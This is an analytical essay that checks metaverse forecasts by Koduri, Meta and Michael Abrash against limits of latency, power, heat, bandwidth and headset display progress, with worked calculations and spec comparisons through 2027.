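In his editorial, Koduri called it "within our reach" to put a petaflop of computing (10^15 operations a second) and a petabyte of data within a millisecond of everyone on Earth. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond. Because that time must cover both the request and the answer, the computer can be at most about 100 km away, and somewhat less in practice because cables do not run straight and equipment along the route adds delay. Covering the world's land would take at least 4,700 circles with a radius of 100 km, each with an area of about 31,400 square kilometers. This is physically possible but would require a large building program.

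Koduri gave looser and tighter versions elsewhere. He told Cutress that the computing should be less than 10 milliseconds away, which is enough time for a signal to reach a machine 1,000 km away and return. In the same answer he wanted a petaflop machine within every 10-mile radius and said the speed of light set that distance, but it does not, because a signal can travel 10 miles of fiber and back in about a sixth of a millisecond. Covering the world's land with machines of that range would take more than 180,000 sites.

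Electricity is a bigger obstacle than distance. At the H100's efficiency, a petaflop of 16-bit computing uses about 700 watts. One H100 in each region would meet the literal aim, but thousands of users would have to share it. If 100 million people each needed a petaflop at once, the chips would draw about 70 gigawatts. The world's AI data centers had a capacity of "roughly tens of gigawatts" by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. This is presumably why Koduri asked for efficiency.

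He was nonetheless sure that computing would spread to local sites. He told Quartz that such "edge" computing had reached about 1% of its eventual prevalence and would get to 90% in five or six years, because growth of this kind is exponential. "It'll happen," he said. That would require prevalence to double every nine to eleven months, and he did not say how to measure it, so the prediction is hard to check. Other executives made similar claims of inevitability about the metaverse as a whole.

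### Heat and battery

A data center can cool a chip that draws 1,000 watts, but a headset sits against someone's face, and nearly all the power it uses turns into heat. Lee, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Full System Architecture Modeling for Wearable Egocentric Contextual AI*, estimated that glasses should stay below about 40°C where they touch the skin, which allows 1 to 2 watts of sustained power. At the H100's efficiency, 2 watts supports fewer than three trillion operations a second, about 1/350 of a petaflop. Manufacturers could easily put more transistors into a pair of glasses, but the wearer could not stand the heat if they all ran at once.

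The battery is a tighter limit for any device meant to last all day. Lee and colleagues, who work at Meta, considered smart glasses weighing about 50 grams, with room for perhaps 10 grams of battery. That battery stores about 3 watt-hours, which leaves 0.2 watts for the whole device over a 15-hour day. A bulkier headset has room for a larger battery, and people may use it for only an hour or two. Microsoft's HoloLens 2, an AR headset, drew more than 7 watts, according to Huzaifa and colleagues. At the energy densities that Lee and colleagues cite, a device drawing 7 watts needs 47 to 70 grams of battery to run for two hours. Running for 15 hours takes 350 to 525 grams, about the weight of the entire Vive Pro.

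Plugging in a headset solves only the battery problem. *XR Offloading Across Multiple Time Scales* (2025) describes a simulation of a headset that could process each request itself or send it to another computer. A method for choosing between these options that accounted for battery limits but not heat let the headset exceed its safe temperature about 5% of the time. The headset overheated more often when it was plugged in.

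Better chips also help the whole device less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues modeled the power use of Aria Gen 2, Meta's research glasses, which sense the wearer's surroundings but don't have to draw a virtual world. The glasses have 145 power-consuming components, and the two that use the most account for about 38% of the total. Even if engineers cut the power use of those two to zero, the total would fall by a factor of only 1/0.62, or about 1.6. Under Amdahl's law, improving one part of a system can never save more than that part's share.

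Sensors, radios and power regulators are partly analog, and analog circuits improve much less than digital ones when manufacturers shrink them. Lee and colleagues expected these parts to become worse bottlenecks over time, and losses from converting the battery's voltage to stay at around 20% of total power. Even a thousandfold gain in digital chips would therefore leave the glasses far short of a thousandfold gain overall. These projections come from a model rather than a finished product, and the researchers hid some values to protect Meta's secrets, but Meta had good reason to hope for a better result.

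### Ways to need less computing

Some evidence supports Koduri's hope that algorithms would supply much of the gain. *SqueezeMe* (2024) describes a way to draw photorealistic full-body avatars on a Quest 3. One step, which adjusts the avatar's appearance as it moves, went from 50 milliseconds to 0.45, a 110-fold gain with no new hardware. Koduri needed about that much from algorithms and chip design. *Efficient 3D Gaussian Head Avatars for Edge Devices* (2026) reports a program that generates new head avatars with up to 94% fewer operations. But Amdahl's law applies to software as well, and after the 110-fold gain in one step, *SqueezeMe* could show three avatars at 72 frames a second, enough for a conversation. Koduri wanted a metaverse for hundreds of millions of people, although no headset would have to draw them all.

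The eye sees fine detail only in a small area at the center of its gaze, so a headset that uses foveated rendering tracks the eyes, draws that area in full detail and draws everything else coarsely. Huzaifa and colleagues give an ideal field of view of 165 by 175 degrees. If a headset drew a window of 20 by 20 degrees sharply and the rest of that field at a sixteenth of the pixel density, the total number of pixels would fall about 13-fold, which would close much of the 43-fold to 70-fold gap in pixels.

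The saving applies only to drawing pixels. Tracking the head, moving the avatars and simulating the world take as much computation as before. If drawing pixels took 60% of the work, a 13-fold reduction there would cut the total by a factor of only about 2.2. Lee and colleagues note that eye tracking also needs extra cameras pointed at the eyes, and that these cameras must sample very quickly to catch sudden movements.

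Another approach is remote rendering, in which a more powerful computer draws the scene and sends the pictures to the headset. *Experimental Studies of Metaverse Streaming* (2024) reports that a strong remote server outperformed rendering on the device in its measurements. Remote rendering avoids the headset's heat limit on graphics because the remote computer produces the heat, but it makes the experience depend on network delay. The headset can hide a little delay by shifting each picture to match the latest head position. The headset also has to keep a radio running. When Lee and colleagues modeled glasses that streamed all their sensor data to a server, the radio was among the larger users of power, and the total was still far above 0.2 watts.

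A second computer in the wearer's pocket can do some of the processing. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes how current products divide the work between the frame, a companion device and outside services, because continuous sensing can require more power than a wearable battery can supply. Meta plans to use a separate computing unit for its 2027 VR glasses. This is sensible engineering, but the wearer has to carry another device, a drawback that chip roadmaps do not include.

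The strongest objection to the thousandfold estimate is that people don't seem to need realism. The popular worlds of Fortnite and Roblox often look like cartoons. Koduri himself told Cutress that there would be many versions of the metaverse, "from the toy cartoony stuff and up," and that all of them would be useful, though the version he looked forward to was photorealistic. The thousandfold estimate therefore applies to photorealism, which a shared 3D world doesn't need to become popular.

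That helps Sweeney's version of the metaverse but weakens the trajectory argument. If simple worlds on ordinary phones can attract a huge audience, a lack of processing power cannot be the main reason others stay out, and growth in chip speed is a poor predictor of how many more people will join.

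## Growth in bandwidth, and the limits on delay

Zuckerberg's letter credited faster connections with bringing video to the internet. A faster connection can mean one with more bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, or one with lower latency, the delay between an action and its visible result. Video on demand needs bandwidth but tolerates considerable latency, because a phone can download the next half-minute of a film while the viewer watches the current one. It can't download a conversation in advance, or what someone will see in a virtual room, where they may turn left or right at any moment. The move to video is therefore evidence about bandwidth but not latency.

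### How fast connections have grown

Jakob Nielsen, a web design consultant, proposed in 1998 that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. According to CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019), he started from a 300-bit-per-second modem in 1984 and found growth of 53% a year up to 1998. He then measured 49% a year over the next decade. *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law* (Knittle, 2016) put the annual growth of the fastest plans on sale closer to 60%. At 50% a year, 300 bits a second in 1984 becomes about 7.5 gigabits a second in 2026.

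Most people buy something much slower. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, found in an older paper that the speeds Americans bought had doubled roughly every four years since 1997, or about 19% a year. Worldwide, the median home download speed was 1.48 megabits a second (Mbps) in 2006 and 10.08 in 2015, according to *You did it Speedtest reaches 50 billion tests*, a post by Ookla, which runs the Speedtest service people use to measure their connections. By November 2025 the median had reached 106.84 Mbps, according to Speedtest data in ISPreview's *2025 vs 2024* (2025). The median therefore grew about 25% a year over 19 years, doubling about every three years. Recent growth has been slower: just under 6% in the year to November 2024, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, and 13% in the year after that.

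The speeds themselves are less certain than their growth, because people choose when to run a test and slow Wi-Fi can lower the result. ISPreview gives a US median of 289 Mbps for November 2025. *HighSpeedInternet.com Releases Annual Report* (2026) gives 132 Mbps for the year to July 2026, from 4.7 million tests on that company's own site and app. The mobile figures are even less certain. Ookla's worldwide mobile median rose from 59 to 93 Mbps in one year, too big a jump for better networks alone to explain, while SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* puts mobile downloads at 48 Mbps.

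Medians also hide a wide gap between countries. The World Bank found that speeds in high-income countries rose by half between 2023 and 2024, to 143 Mbps, while the median in low-income and lower-middle-income countries stagnated below 25 Mbps.

People have been using the extra capacity. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) estimates that since 2021 traffic has grown 16% a year on fixed networks and 19% a year on mobile networks. Ericsson's *Mobile traffic update* shows monthly mobile traffic rising about sevenfold between 2019 and 2026, though annual growth slowed for most of that period.

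### Streaming a headset's view

Meta asked the telecommunications industry for much more. Rabinovitsj (2022) wrote in *The next big connectivity challenge*, on Meta's website, that streaming immersive video would take "revolutionary improvements in network throughput." He noted that a 720p video on a phone needs 1.3 to 1.6 Mbps, but a display centimeters from the eyes needs far more pixels to look equally sharp.

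The size of the gap depends on the display and on how hard the sender compresses the pictures. Take a headset that shows each eye an image of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, 90 times a second, with 24 bits for each pixel:

2 × 4,000 × 4,000 × 90 × 24 ≈ 69 billion bits a second

No ordinary home connection could carry 69 Gbps, and even Nielsen's high-end user would not have that speed until about 2032. Compression at 200 to 1, a plausible ratio, would reduce the requirement to about 350 Mbps. *Are We Ready for Metaverse?* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites more than 10 Mbps for a game that a remote server renders and streams as 1080p video at 60 frames a second. Uncompressed, that video would take 3 Gbps, so the compression is at most 300 to 1.

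A stream of 350 Mbps is more than 200 times the phone video and more than three times the median home connection worldwide. The medians for Singapore (401 Mbps) and Chile (353 Mbps) already exceed it, and Ookla's US median is not far below. In the first half of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla*, the median was 375 Mbps for AT&T's fiber customers and 276 Mbps for customers of T-Mobile, the fastest US mobile network. If the worldwide median keeps growing at 25% a year, it will pass 350 Mbps in 2031. If it grows at 13% a year, it will do so in 2035.

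Foveated rendering, which draws full detail only where the wearer is looking, would reduce the data streamed as well as the rendering work. With a sharp window of 20 by 20 degrees on a display of 100 by 100, and a sixteenth of the pixel density elsewhere, the stream shrinks tenfold, to about 35 Mbps, which most homes in rich countries could receive today. But the server has to receive the new eye position and send a new sharp window before the wearer notices the blur, so the method requires a shorter delay.

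### How much delay people tolerate

Meta's staff gave several figures for acceptable delay. Rabinovitsj wrote that video calls and cloud games work with a round trip of 75 to 150 milliseconds, and that complex multiplayer games may need less than 30, but that a headset needs single-digit or low double-digit milliseconds. His colleague Dan Rampton set a target of 25 milliseconds for the metaverse and 50 for VR work rooms, according to RCR Wireless's *'We must lock arms:' Meta exec calls for collaboration on metaverse*. According to CircleID's *Getting Ready for the Metaverse* (2022), Rampton asked for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Deloitte's *Metaverse infrastructure* warns of lag above 50 milliseconds. These are engineering targets from companies with an interest in better networks, and they mix two kinds of delay that have different limits.

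The strictest targets apply to the delay between a headset wearer's own movement and the change in the picture. A headset fills the view, so if the picture lags behind a turn of the head, the whole room seems to slide, which can make people sick. The limit is looser for the delay before someone else sees what the wearer did. *A First Look at Immersive Telepresence on Apple Vision Pro* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 100 milliseconds for a good 3D conversation.

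If a remote server draws the picture, the stricter limit applies to the network. Suppose the total delay allowed is 20 milliseconds. At 90 pictures a second, the server may take 11 milliseconds to draw each one, which leaves 9. Signals travel through fiber at 200 km per millisecond, so for a round trip in 9 milliseconds the server can be at most 900 km away. In practice it must be much closer, because compressing the picture, decompressing it and sending it over the home's Wi-Fi also take time.

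According to ISPreview, the median fixed connection worldwide has a delay of 9 milliseconds, enough to use up the whole remainder. That delay was unchanged from a year earlier, while download speed rose 13%. Mobile delay fell only from 27 to 25 milliseconds. Engineers can keep adding bandwidth by laying more fiber, sending more colors of light down each fiber or using more radio spectrum. They can reduce delay by removing queues and detours, but not below the time a signal takes to travel the distance.

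New York and San Francisco are about 4,100 km apart, so a round trip through a straight fiber would take 41 milliseconds. Cheng and Wu (2024) measured more than 80 milliseconds between the US coasts, so better routes could at most halve the delay. From London to Sydney, about 17,000 km, a signal takes 85 milliseconds one way, leaving 15 of the 100-millisecond budget for capturing a movement, processing it and drawing the result. Laser links between satellites could lower these minimum delays by up to a third, because light travels faster through empty space than through glass, but no later generation of network will remove them.

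Meta wanted many more data centers near users, which would help with the first delay but do little for two friends on different continents, whose signals still have to cross the ocean. Rampton also noted that delay often doubles in fast games with several players.

### Drawing the world on the headset

Existing virtual worlds avoid the stricter limit by storing the world on the headset and drawing the view there instead of streaming it. The picture can then respond to a turn of the head without waiting for the network, which only has to carry other people's positions, movements and speech.

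Cheng and Wu's 2022 study measured five social VR platforms, AltspaceVR, Horizon Worlds, Mozilla Hubs, Rec Room and VRChat, and found no sign that any of them drew scenes remotely. With two people in a room, four of the five sent and received less than 0.1 Mbps. Meta's Horizon Worlds, which had the most human-looking avatars, used about 0.75 Mbps up and 0.41 down. Even with four people talking in VRChat, *Experimental Studies of Metaverse Streaming* recorded only 0.04 Mbps of incoming data per person. Meta's Workrooms was heavier, at 2 to 3 Mbps down for two people, according to *Will Metaverse be NextG Internet?*

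This requires a download beforehand. Rabinovitsj warned that a complex scene with many avatars could take several hours to download. At 100 Mbps, a three-hour download would be 135 gigabytes, far more than any in the 2022 study. Rec Room's whole app was 1.41 gigabytes, which would take under two minutes to download on today's median home connection. AltspaceVR and VRChat downloaded another 10 to 30 megabytes at the start. The five worlds kept the downloads small partly by using backgrounds that users could not change. Loading can still be a nuisance when several headsets share a connection, as *Network traffic in the metaverse* found for people attending a virtual event from the same place.

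Apple's Vision Pro headset shows that a more lifelike image of a caller need not take more data. In a FaceTime call, each user sees the others as "spatial personas," 3D models of the head and hands that their owners capture in advance. Cheng and colleagues measured about 0.7 Mbps for a persona, against about 2 Mbps for an ordinary flat FaceTime video and more than 4 for Webex. They compressed ten 3D head models of similar complexity and found that streaming them would take about 108 Mbps, while sending only 74 tracked points on a person's eyes, mouth and hands took 0.64 Mbps. FaceTime apparently sends something similar, and the receiving headset moves its stored model to match.

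They also added up to a second of network delay and had one user step abruptly to the side to see the other's ear. The view from the new angle appeared within 16 milliseconds of the real objects in the room, however long the network delay. Changes in the other person's expression, such as a smile, would still have arrived up to a second late.

The method has limits. When a user put a sticker on their face, the other person didn't see it, because the stored model had no sticker. The persona also disappeared when the researchers cut the upload speed to 0.7 Mbps, since the headset seems to need all the data and cannot switch to a blurrier version as video does. Streaming a photorealistic copy of one person's whole moving body, captured live, can take more than 1 gigabit a second.

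### Crowds

A streaming company can send one film to ten million people by copying it in advance to servers near them. The viewers don't interact, so it doesn't matter if some are several seconds behind others. In a live virtual room, each person's movements have to reach everyone else almost as soon as they happen, so they can't be copied in advance.

In the 2022 study, the servers mostly forwarded each person's data to everyone else. Horizon Worlds needed about 4.5 Mbps per person with 15 people present, and Cheng and colleagues estimated about 30 Mbps with 100. If that growth continued, each person in a crowd of 10,000 would need 3 Gbps, or 30 Tbps in total. Sending 720p video to 10,000 phones takes about 15 Gbps in total, roughly 2,000 times less.

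Faster connections relax this limit. When the study appeared, the FCC's standard for broadband was 25 Mbps, too little for a Horizon Worlds event of 100 people. The standard is now 100 Mbps, and TelecomLead's *US Broadband Speeds Surge in H2 2025* reports that in 45 states at least 60% of users had 100 Mbps for downloads and 20 Mbps for uploads. Considering only bandwidth, 100 Mbps would support a room of more than 300 people.

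The headset reaches its limit long before that. With 15 people in the room, Mozilla Hubs fell from 72 frames per second to 33, and even Horizon Worlds, which performed best, lost a quarter of its frame rate. On the Vision Pro, rendering a call with five people sometimes took more than 9 of the 11 milliseconds available for each frame, which is probably why Apple allows no more than five personas. Servers can be a smaller problem. *Ubiq* (2021), which describes a research system for social VR, reports that one modest server handled 50 people before delays rose significantly.

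AltspaceVR reduced the data it sent by giving each user only the avatars within a window of about 150 degrees, a technique that can save up to 58%. The server must predict where the user will be looking when the data arrives, and a wrong prediction leaves avatars missing from the scene.

Platforms usually handle large crowds by splitting them up. Horizon Worlds admitted at most 16 people to a public event in 2022, and a standard Fortnite match holds 100. Larger gatherings are divided among copies of the same place. This works for play and conversation, since people don't talk to thousands of others at once. But it falls short of Stephenson's definition of a metaverse, a universe that all users perceive in the same way, and of Sweeney's prediction of a point where "everybody's there." Distance adds delay even for small groups. Cheng and colleagues found that the apps they tested on the Vision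 Pro used a server near whoever started the call. With a server in Texas, every US user's round trip took less than 70 milliseconds, but only 20% of round trips took less than 20 milliseconds, compared with 38% for a server in Virginia.

### Was bandwidth ever the constraint?

Most existing virtual worlds use less data than a video streamed to a phone, so bandwidth did not limit them, at least in countries with good connections.

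| What the connection carries | Mbps to each person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Four people talking in VRChat | 0.04 | *Experimental Studies of Metaverse Streaming* |
| FaceTime call with a 3D persona | 0.7 | Cheng and colleagues, 2024 |
| 720p video on a phone | 1.3 to 1.6 | Rabinovitsj |
| Fifteen people in Horizon Worlds | 4.5 | Cheng and colleagues, 2022 |
| Game drawn remotely, on a flat screen | more than 25 | Cheng and colleagues, 2022 |
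| Median home connection, November 2025 | 107 available | ISPreview |
| VR game drawn remotely | more than 120 | Cheng and colleagues, 2022 |
| The worked example, compressed | 350 | Calculation above |

The median home connection of 2015, at 10 Mbps, could have carried a 15-person Horizon Worlds event twice over. Speeds have since risen tenfold.

These worlds may use little data partly because limited bandwidth forced their designers to make them crude. The 2022 study found that better avatars took about ten times as much data, and live capture of a whole body would need more than the median upload speed of 57 Mbps. But the headset's own processor also limited the designers, and the Vision Pro's persona shows that they can add a good deal of realism without much more traffic.

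Bandwidth would matter more if remote servers drew the images, since a fast connection could then make up for a weak chip. This is the best case for Meta's requests, and many homes in rich countries are already close to the speeds it requires. But not every user is near enough to a server, and fixing that takes more data centers rather than faster downloads. In poorer countries, where the median download speed is below 25 Mbps, bandwidth does rule out remote drawing for now. The third of the world's people who are offline can't use any version of the metaverse.

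By the time Zuckerberg renamed his company Meta, download speeds were no longer much of an obstacle to social VR for most people in rich countries, so further growth in bandwidth is a poor reason to expect them to join.

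## Improvements in displays and optics

Headset displays had far more room to improve than home internet connections did. In 2021 nobody could buy a headset whose picture passed for the real world, so better displays are a more plausible candidate for what was missing. They also provide a good test of forecasting. In October 2016 Michael Abrash, chief scientist at Oculus, the headset maker that Facebook had bought in 2014, predicted at a developer conference what headsets would be like in 2021, mostly in numbers. Few people knew the hardware better, so if experts can extrapolate component trends in any field, they should be able to do it in this one.

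### What Abrash predicted

The best headsets of 2016, the Oculus Rift and the HTC Vive, gave each eye 1080 by 1200 pixels and a field of view of about 100 degrees. Their sharpness was about 15 pixels per degree of the wearer's view. Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Predicts the Next 5 Years of VR Technology* (2016) reports that Abrash expected headsets within five years to have about 4,000 by 4,000 pixels per eye, 30 pixels per degree and a field of view of 140 degrees.

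He also expected variable focus. When people look at a near object, they turn both eyes inward and refocus them at the same time. Headsets in 2016 had a fixed focus of about 2 meters, so users' eyes turned inward for near virtual objects without refocusing. According to UploadVR's *4K Headsets, 'Perfect' Eye-Tracking, and 'Augmented VR'* (2016), Abrash thought this would be "good to fix" and named several candidate technologies. None was good enough yet, but he was confident that at least one would be.

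Abrash's predictions were ambitious. A 4,000 by 4,000 panel has 16 million pixels, about 12 times as many as the Rift had for each eye, so the pixel count would have to double every 1.4 years. Driving such a display would require foveated rendering, which depends on nearly perfect eye tracking. Abrash called eye tracking the greatest risk to his predictions. He also predicted that headsets would be lighter, that high-end ones would be wireless, and that tracking of bare hands would become standard.

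Even a headset that met all of Abrash's predictions would fall far short of the eye. He estimated that people can see about 120 pixels per degree over at least 220 degrees, which would take some 26,400 pixels across, but he predicted only 4,000. Other researchers use a lower standard of 60 pixels per degree, which is enough to read the 20/20 line of an eye chart. The figure of roughly 200 million pixels for Huzaifa and colleagues' ideal headset is based on that standard. By the same standard, 30 pixels per degree corresponds to 20/40 vision, the usual minimum for an American driver's license, and Abrash said that headsets would be good enough to pass that test.

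### Why sharpness and width compete

A headset's average sharpness is the number of pixels across divided by the degrees they cover. Abrash's 4,000 pixels over 140 degrees give about 29 per degree, so his figures are consistent with each other. The same panel would give 40 pixels per degree over 100 degrees, and 60 over 67 degrees. A manufacturer can therefore double a headset's average sharpness by halving its field of view, without any technical progress. Manufacturers usually quote sharpness at the center, where lenses tend to concentrate the pixels. This is why Meta can advertise 25 pixels per degree for the Quest 3, although its 2,064 pixels over 110 degrees average 19.

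Meta has built headsets at both extremes of the trade-off between sharpness and field of view. *Windows on the Future* (Jaloza, 2025), on Meta's website, describes two research headsets. Tiramisu has 90 pixels per degree, sharper than the 20/20 standard, but its view is only 33 degrees wide. Boba 3 covers 180 by 120 degrees with about 4,000 by 4,000 pixels per eye, but has only 30 pixels per degree at the center. The same trade-off appears in one of Meta's products. Road to VR's *Meta Unveils Ray-Ban Smart Glasses with Display, Launching for $800 This Month* reports that the glasses' small display has 42 pixels per degree, more than any VR headset Meta had sold by then. The display needs only 600 by 600 pixels to do this, about 8% as many as one eye of a Quest 3, because it covers just 20 degrees.

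Lenses also involve a trade-off. Many recent headsets use pancake lenses, which reflect light back and forth so that the screen can sit close to the eye. Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Dives Deep Into the Near Future* reports Abrash's view in 2018 that a pancake lens could give a headset a very wide field of view or make it compact, "but not both at the same time."

### The 2018 review

Two years later, Abrash judged his predictions "pretty much on track" and thought he had been too cautious about displays. His main evidence was Half Dome, a Facebook prototype with a 140-degree field of view and variable focus. UploadVR's *Mixing Realities, True Haptics And Photorealistic Humans* (2018) quotes him as saying that it "achieved two of my three display predictions three years early." Other companies had already shown panels with the resolution he predicted, and he thought adding them would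 be straightforward. He admitted that he had been too specific about timing and expected most of what he had described to reach consumers in 2022, a year late.

The review gave the prototype too much credit. Half Dome proved that engineers could build a headset with a wide field of view and variable focus, but it gave little indication of when anyone would sell one. Engineers narrowed the field of view in the next versions, to make one more compact and to let the other change focus without moving parts. UploadVR's *Meta Shares Details Of Ultra-Wide FOV & "Hyperrealistic VR" Prototype Headsets* (2025) calls what happened to wide fields of view "a decade of stagnation."

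In the same talk, Abrash recalled Steve Jobs's reaction to seeing the Xerox Alto, an early personal computer, in 1979: "You couldn't argue about the inevitability, it was so obvious." Abrash then asked the audience to imagine a light, stylish visor with a 200-degree view, sharpness to match the eye and realistic sound. "If that existed, we'd be playing, working and connecting in it every day," he said. This claim about adoption is the unstated premise of the trajectory argument. Abrash offered no evidence for it, and nobody can test it until such a visor exists. It may still be right, and the slow progress of real headsets doesn't refute it.

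### What reached the shops

The table compares the forecast with headsets from 2016, 2021 and late 2026, and with the glasses Meta plans to sell in 2027. Most of the recent figures come from Heaney's *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (2026), *Steam Frame Specs* (2026) and iFixit's *Galaxy XR*.

| Headset | Pixels per eye | Field of view | Pixels per degree | Focus | Weight | Price |
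|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift, 2016 | 1080 × 1200 | about 100° | 15 | Fixed | 470 g | $599, plus a PC |
| **Abrash's forecast for 2021** | about 4000 × 4000 | 140° | 30 | Variable | Lighter | None given |
| Quest 2, on sale in 2021 | 1832 × 1920 | under 100° | 20 | Fixed | 503 g | $299 |
| Quest 3S, 2026 | 1832 × 1920 | under 96° | 20 | Fixed | 514 g | $300 at launch in 2024 |
| Quest 3, 2026 | 2064 × 2208 | 110° × 96° | 25 | Fixed | 515 g | $600 |
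| Valve's Steam Frame, 2026 | 2160 × 2160 | up to 110° × 110° | about 25 | Fixed | 440 g | $1,059 |
| Samsung Galaxy XR, 2026 | 3552 × 3840 | 109° × 100° | about 33 on average | Fixed | 544 g, battery separate | $1,800 |
| Apple Vision Pro, 2026 | about 11.5 million in total | Apple gives none | 34 | Fixed | over 590 g, battery separate | $3,500 |
| Meta VR Glasses, spring 2027 | 2412 × 2288 | 70° × 66° | 37 | Meta has announced no variable focus | about 100 g, computer and battery separate | $1,300 |

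Android Central's *Meta's Tiramisu and Boba prototype headsets deliver hyperrealistic VR* (2025) is the source for the Vision Pro's sharpness. The headset's weight is less certain. MacRumors gives more than 1.3 pounds (590 g), while iDrop News' *The M5 Vision Pro Is Now on Sale* gives more than 1.5 pounds (680 g) for the latest model with its new band.

By the end of 2021, the forecast had clearly failed for consumer headsets. The Quest 2 had about 3.5 million pixels per eye, less than a quarter of the number Abrash predicted, and its field of view was no wider than the Rift's. The Valve Index, a $999 headset for enthusiasts, had even fewer pixels. Specialist manufacturers did better on individual specifications. Pimax sold bulky headsets with very wide fields of view, and Varjo sold professional headsets sharper than 30 pixels per degree for thousands of dollars.

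The wider list of predictions did better than the four headline numbers. In products from large consumer companies, the items came true as follows:

| Predicted for 2021 | When it reached a product |
|---|---|
| Hand tracking without controllers | On time, on the Quest 2 |
| Wireless headsets | On time, on the Quest 2 |
| Eye tracking good enough for foveated rendering | October 2022, on Meta's Quest Pro |
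| 30 pixels per degree | February 2024, on the Vision Pro |
| 4,000 by 4,000 pixels per eye | Nearly, in October 2025: the Galaxy XR has 85% as many pixels |
| Lighter headsets | September 2026, if the Steam Frame's 440 g counts against the Rift's 470 g |
| 140-degree field of view | Not yet |
| Variable focus | Not yet |

Abrash's predictions were most accurate where software and cheap cameras were enough. Facebook added hand tracking to its headsets with an update that used their existing cameras. The improvements in sharpness and resolution required new panels and came three or four years late. The two predictions that still haven't come true are the ones he had said would require new displays and optics. Eye tracking, which he considered the riskiest prediction, arrived only a year late, in the year given in his revised forecast.

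The weight comparison favors the Rift, which relied on a PC for computing and power, while the Quest 2 and Steam Frame carry a computer and a battery. Pixels per eye at about $600 rose 3.5-fold from the Rift to the Quest 3 in 2026, or a doubling every five and a half years. The improvement in value was larger than that, because a Rift buyer also needed a gaming PC.

Abrash's 2014 predictions had been looser. He said that eye tracking would "almost certainly be a part of the future of VR," that graphics would have to improve, and that social VR would become a core use. UploadVR's *Oculus Chief Scientist VR Industry Predictions* (2016) judged most of them right after two years, and thought the boldest, that VR would eventually involve all the senses, would probably come true one day. These predictions are hard to fault because none had a deadline. His later ones included a date and some numbers,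 so readers could check which parts were wrong.

### What laboratories can build

By 2025 engineers had built everything on Abrash's list, though not in one headset. Half Dome had variable focus and the predicted field of view. Boba 3 had the predicted resolution and sharpness, and a wider field of view than he had predicted. Jaloza also mentions Butterscotch Varifocal, a prototype with a sharp image and variable focus that Meta showed in 2023.

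Boba 3 comes closest to a real product. It uses displays already in mass production and lenses similar to the Quest 3's. The version without cameras for showing the room weighs 660 g, a little less than a Quest 3 with a comparable hard strap. UploadVR's *Meta Boba 3 Prototype Hands-On* (2025) concluded that a very wide view no longer requires a much bulkier headset, which had been the usual objection. Abrash's 2018 trade-off between a wide view and a compact headset still applies to a slim visor, but less so to a headset of ordinary size.

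The prototype also depended on advances in graphics chips driven by AI and gaming. Yang Zhao, one of the optical scientists behind Boba 3, told Jaloza that he could not have run it in 2017 because no computer then could have handled so many pixels.

### What consumers can afford

Boba 3 needs a top-of-the-line PC, and Zhao said it would not "easily hit a mass-market price point." Meta's Orion AR glasses, a more extreme case, weigh 98 g, but each prototype reportedly cost $10,000, according to Road to VR's *Meta Orion Interview Dives Deep Into Details Like Resolution, Battery Life*.

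Among headsets on sale, those with sharper displays cost much more. The Quest 3 has 25 pixels per degree and costs $600, while the two headsets from large companies that exceed 30 pixels per degree cost $1,800 and $3,500. These two use micro-OLED panels, which manufacturers build on silicon, the material of computer chips, so that the pixels can be very small. UploadVR reports that Meta canceled a high-end headset planned for 2027 because of the panels' high cost.

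In 2016 headset makers could rely on the smartphone industry for cheap displays. Hunt (2017), then at Oculus, wrote in *Frontiers in Virtual Reality Headsets* that smartphones had made very dense OLED panels inexpensive and widely available, along with the motion sensors that headsets need. But people hold a phone at some distance from their eyes, so phone makers have little reason to buy panels much denser than today's. That probably explains part of the delay, because the trend Abrash was extrapolating owed much to the phone market, and its next step required denser panels than phones needed.

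Meta's VR glasses show how hard it is to predict price and date even a year or two ahead. UploadVR's *Meta's Ultralight Headset With Puck Will Reportedly Cost "Less Than $1000"* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the device would cost less than $1,000, and gave 2026 as the expected release. In December 2025 an internal memo moved the release to the first half of 2027, according to Road to VR's *Meta Delays Puck-Tethered XR Headset to 2027*. In September 2026 Meta announced the device for the following spring at $1,299.99. Meta never publicly promised the earlier price or date, which came from leaks, but it already had a specific product in development and still missed both.

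### What people can wear for hours

Abrash's ideal use for VR was a workspace with as many virtual screens as the wearer wanted, and he knew it would have to be comfortable all day. No headset on sale in 2026 is close to that, if only because of battery life. Reviewers got one to two hours from the Steam Frame, and Samsung's separate battery lasts up to two hours, according to PhoneArena.

A headset's comfort depends on both its weight and where that weight sits. Valve put the Steam Frame's battery at the back of the strap, so only 185 g of its 440 g hang in front of the face. Engadget's *Samsung Galaxy XR hands-on* describes some pressure after a longer session with the Galaxy XR but almost immediate discomfort with the Vision Pro. That is one reviewer's experience, though MacRumors also described the Vision Pro as hard to wear for long periods.

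Meta's 2027 glasses reduce weight more directly by moving the computer and battery out of the frame and into a puck that the wearer carries in a pocket. A thin cable supplies power and data. Abrash had suggested splitting a headset in two in 2018, and hoped that the link could be wireless. Road to VR quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, as saying that a wireless link doesn't help much because the headset still needs its own battery, which is a major part of the weight. With a cable, the frame weighs about 100 g, a fifth as much as a Quest 3. Meta (2026) says that people "can comfortably wear" the glasses "for hours." Buyers can't test that claim yet, but the low weight makes it much more believable than it would be for any earlier headset.

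The glasses cover only 70 by 66 degrees, less than half the area of the Quest 3's view. They have 37 pixels per degree to the Quest 3's 25, but most of that gain comes from the narrower view. They have about 21% more pixels per eye, which would give only about 27 or 28 pixels per degree over the Quest 3's field of view. Abrash predicted a 140-degree field of view for 2021. Six years after that date, Meta's newest device will have half that, which is less than the Rift had in 2016.

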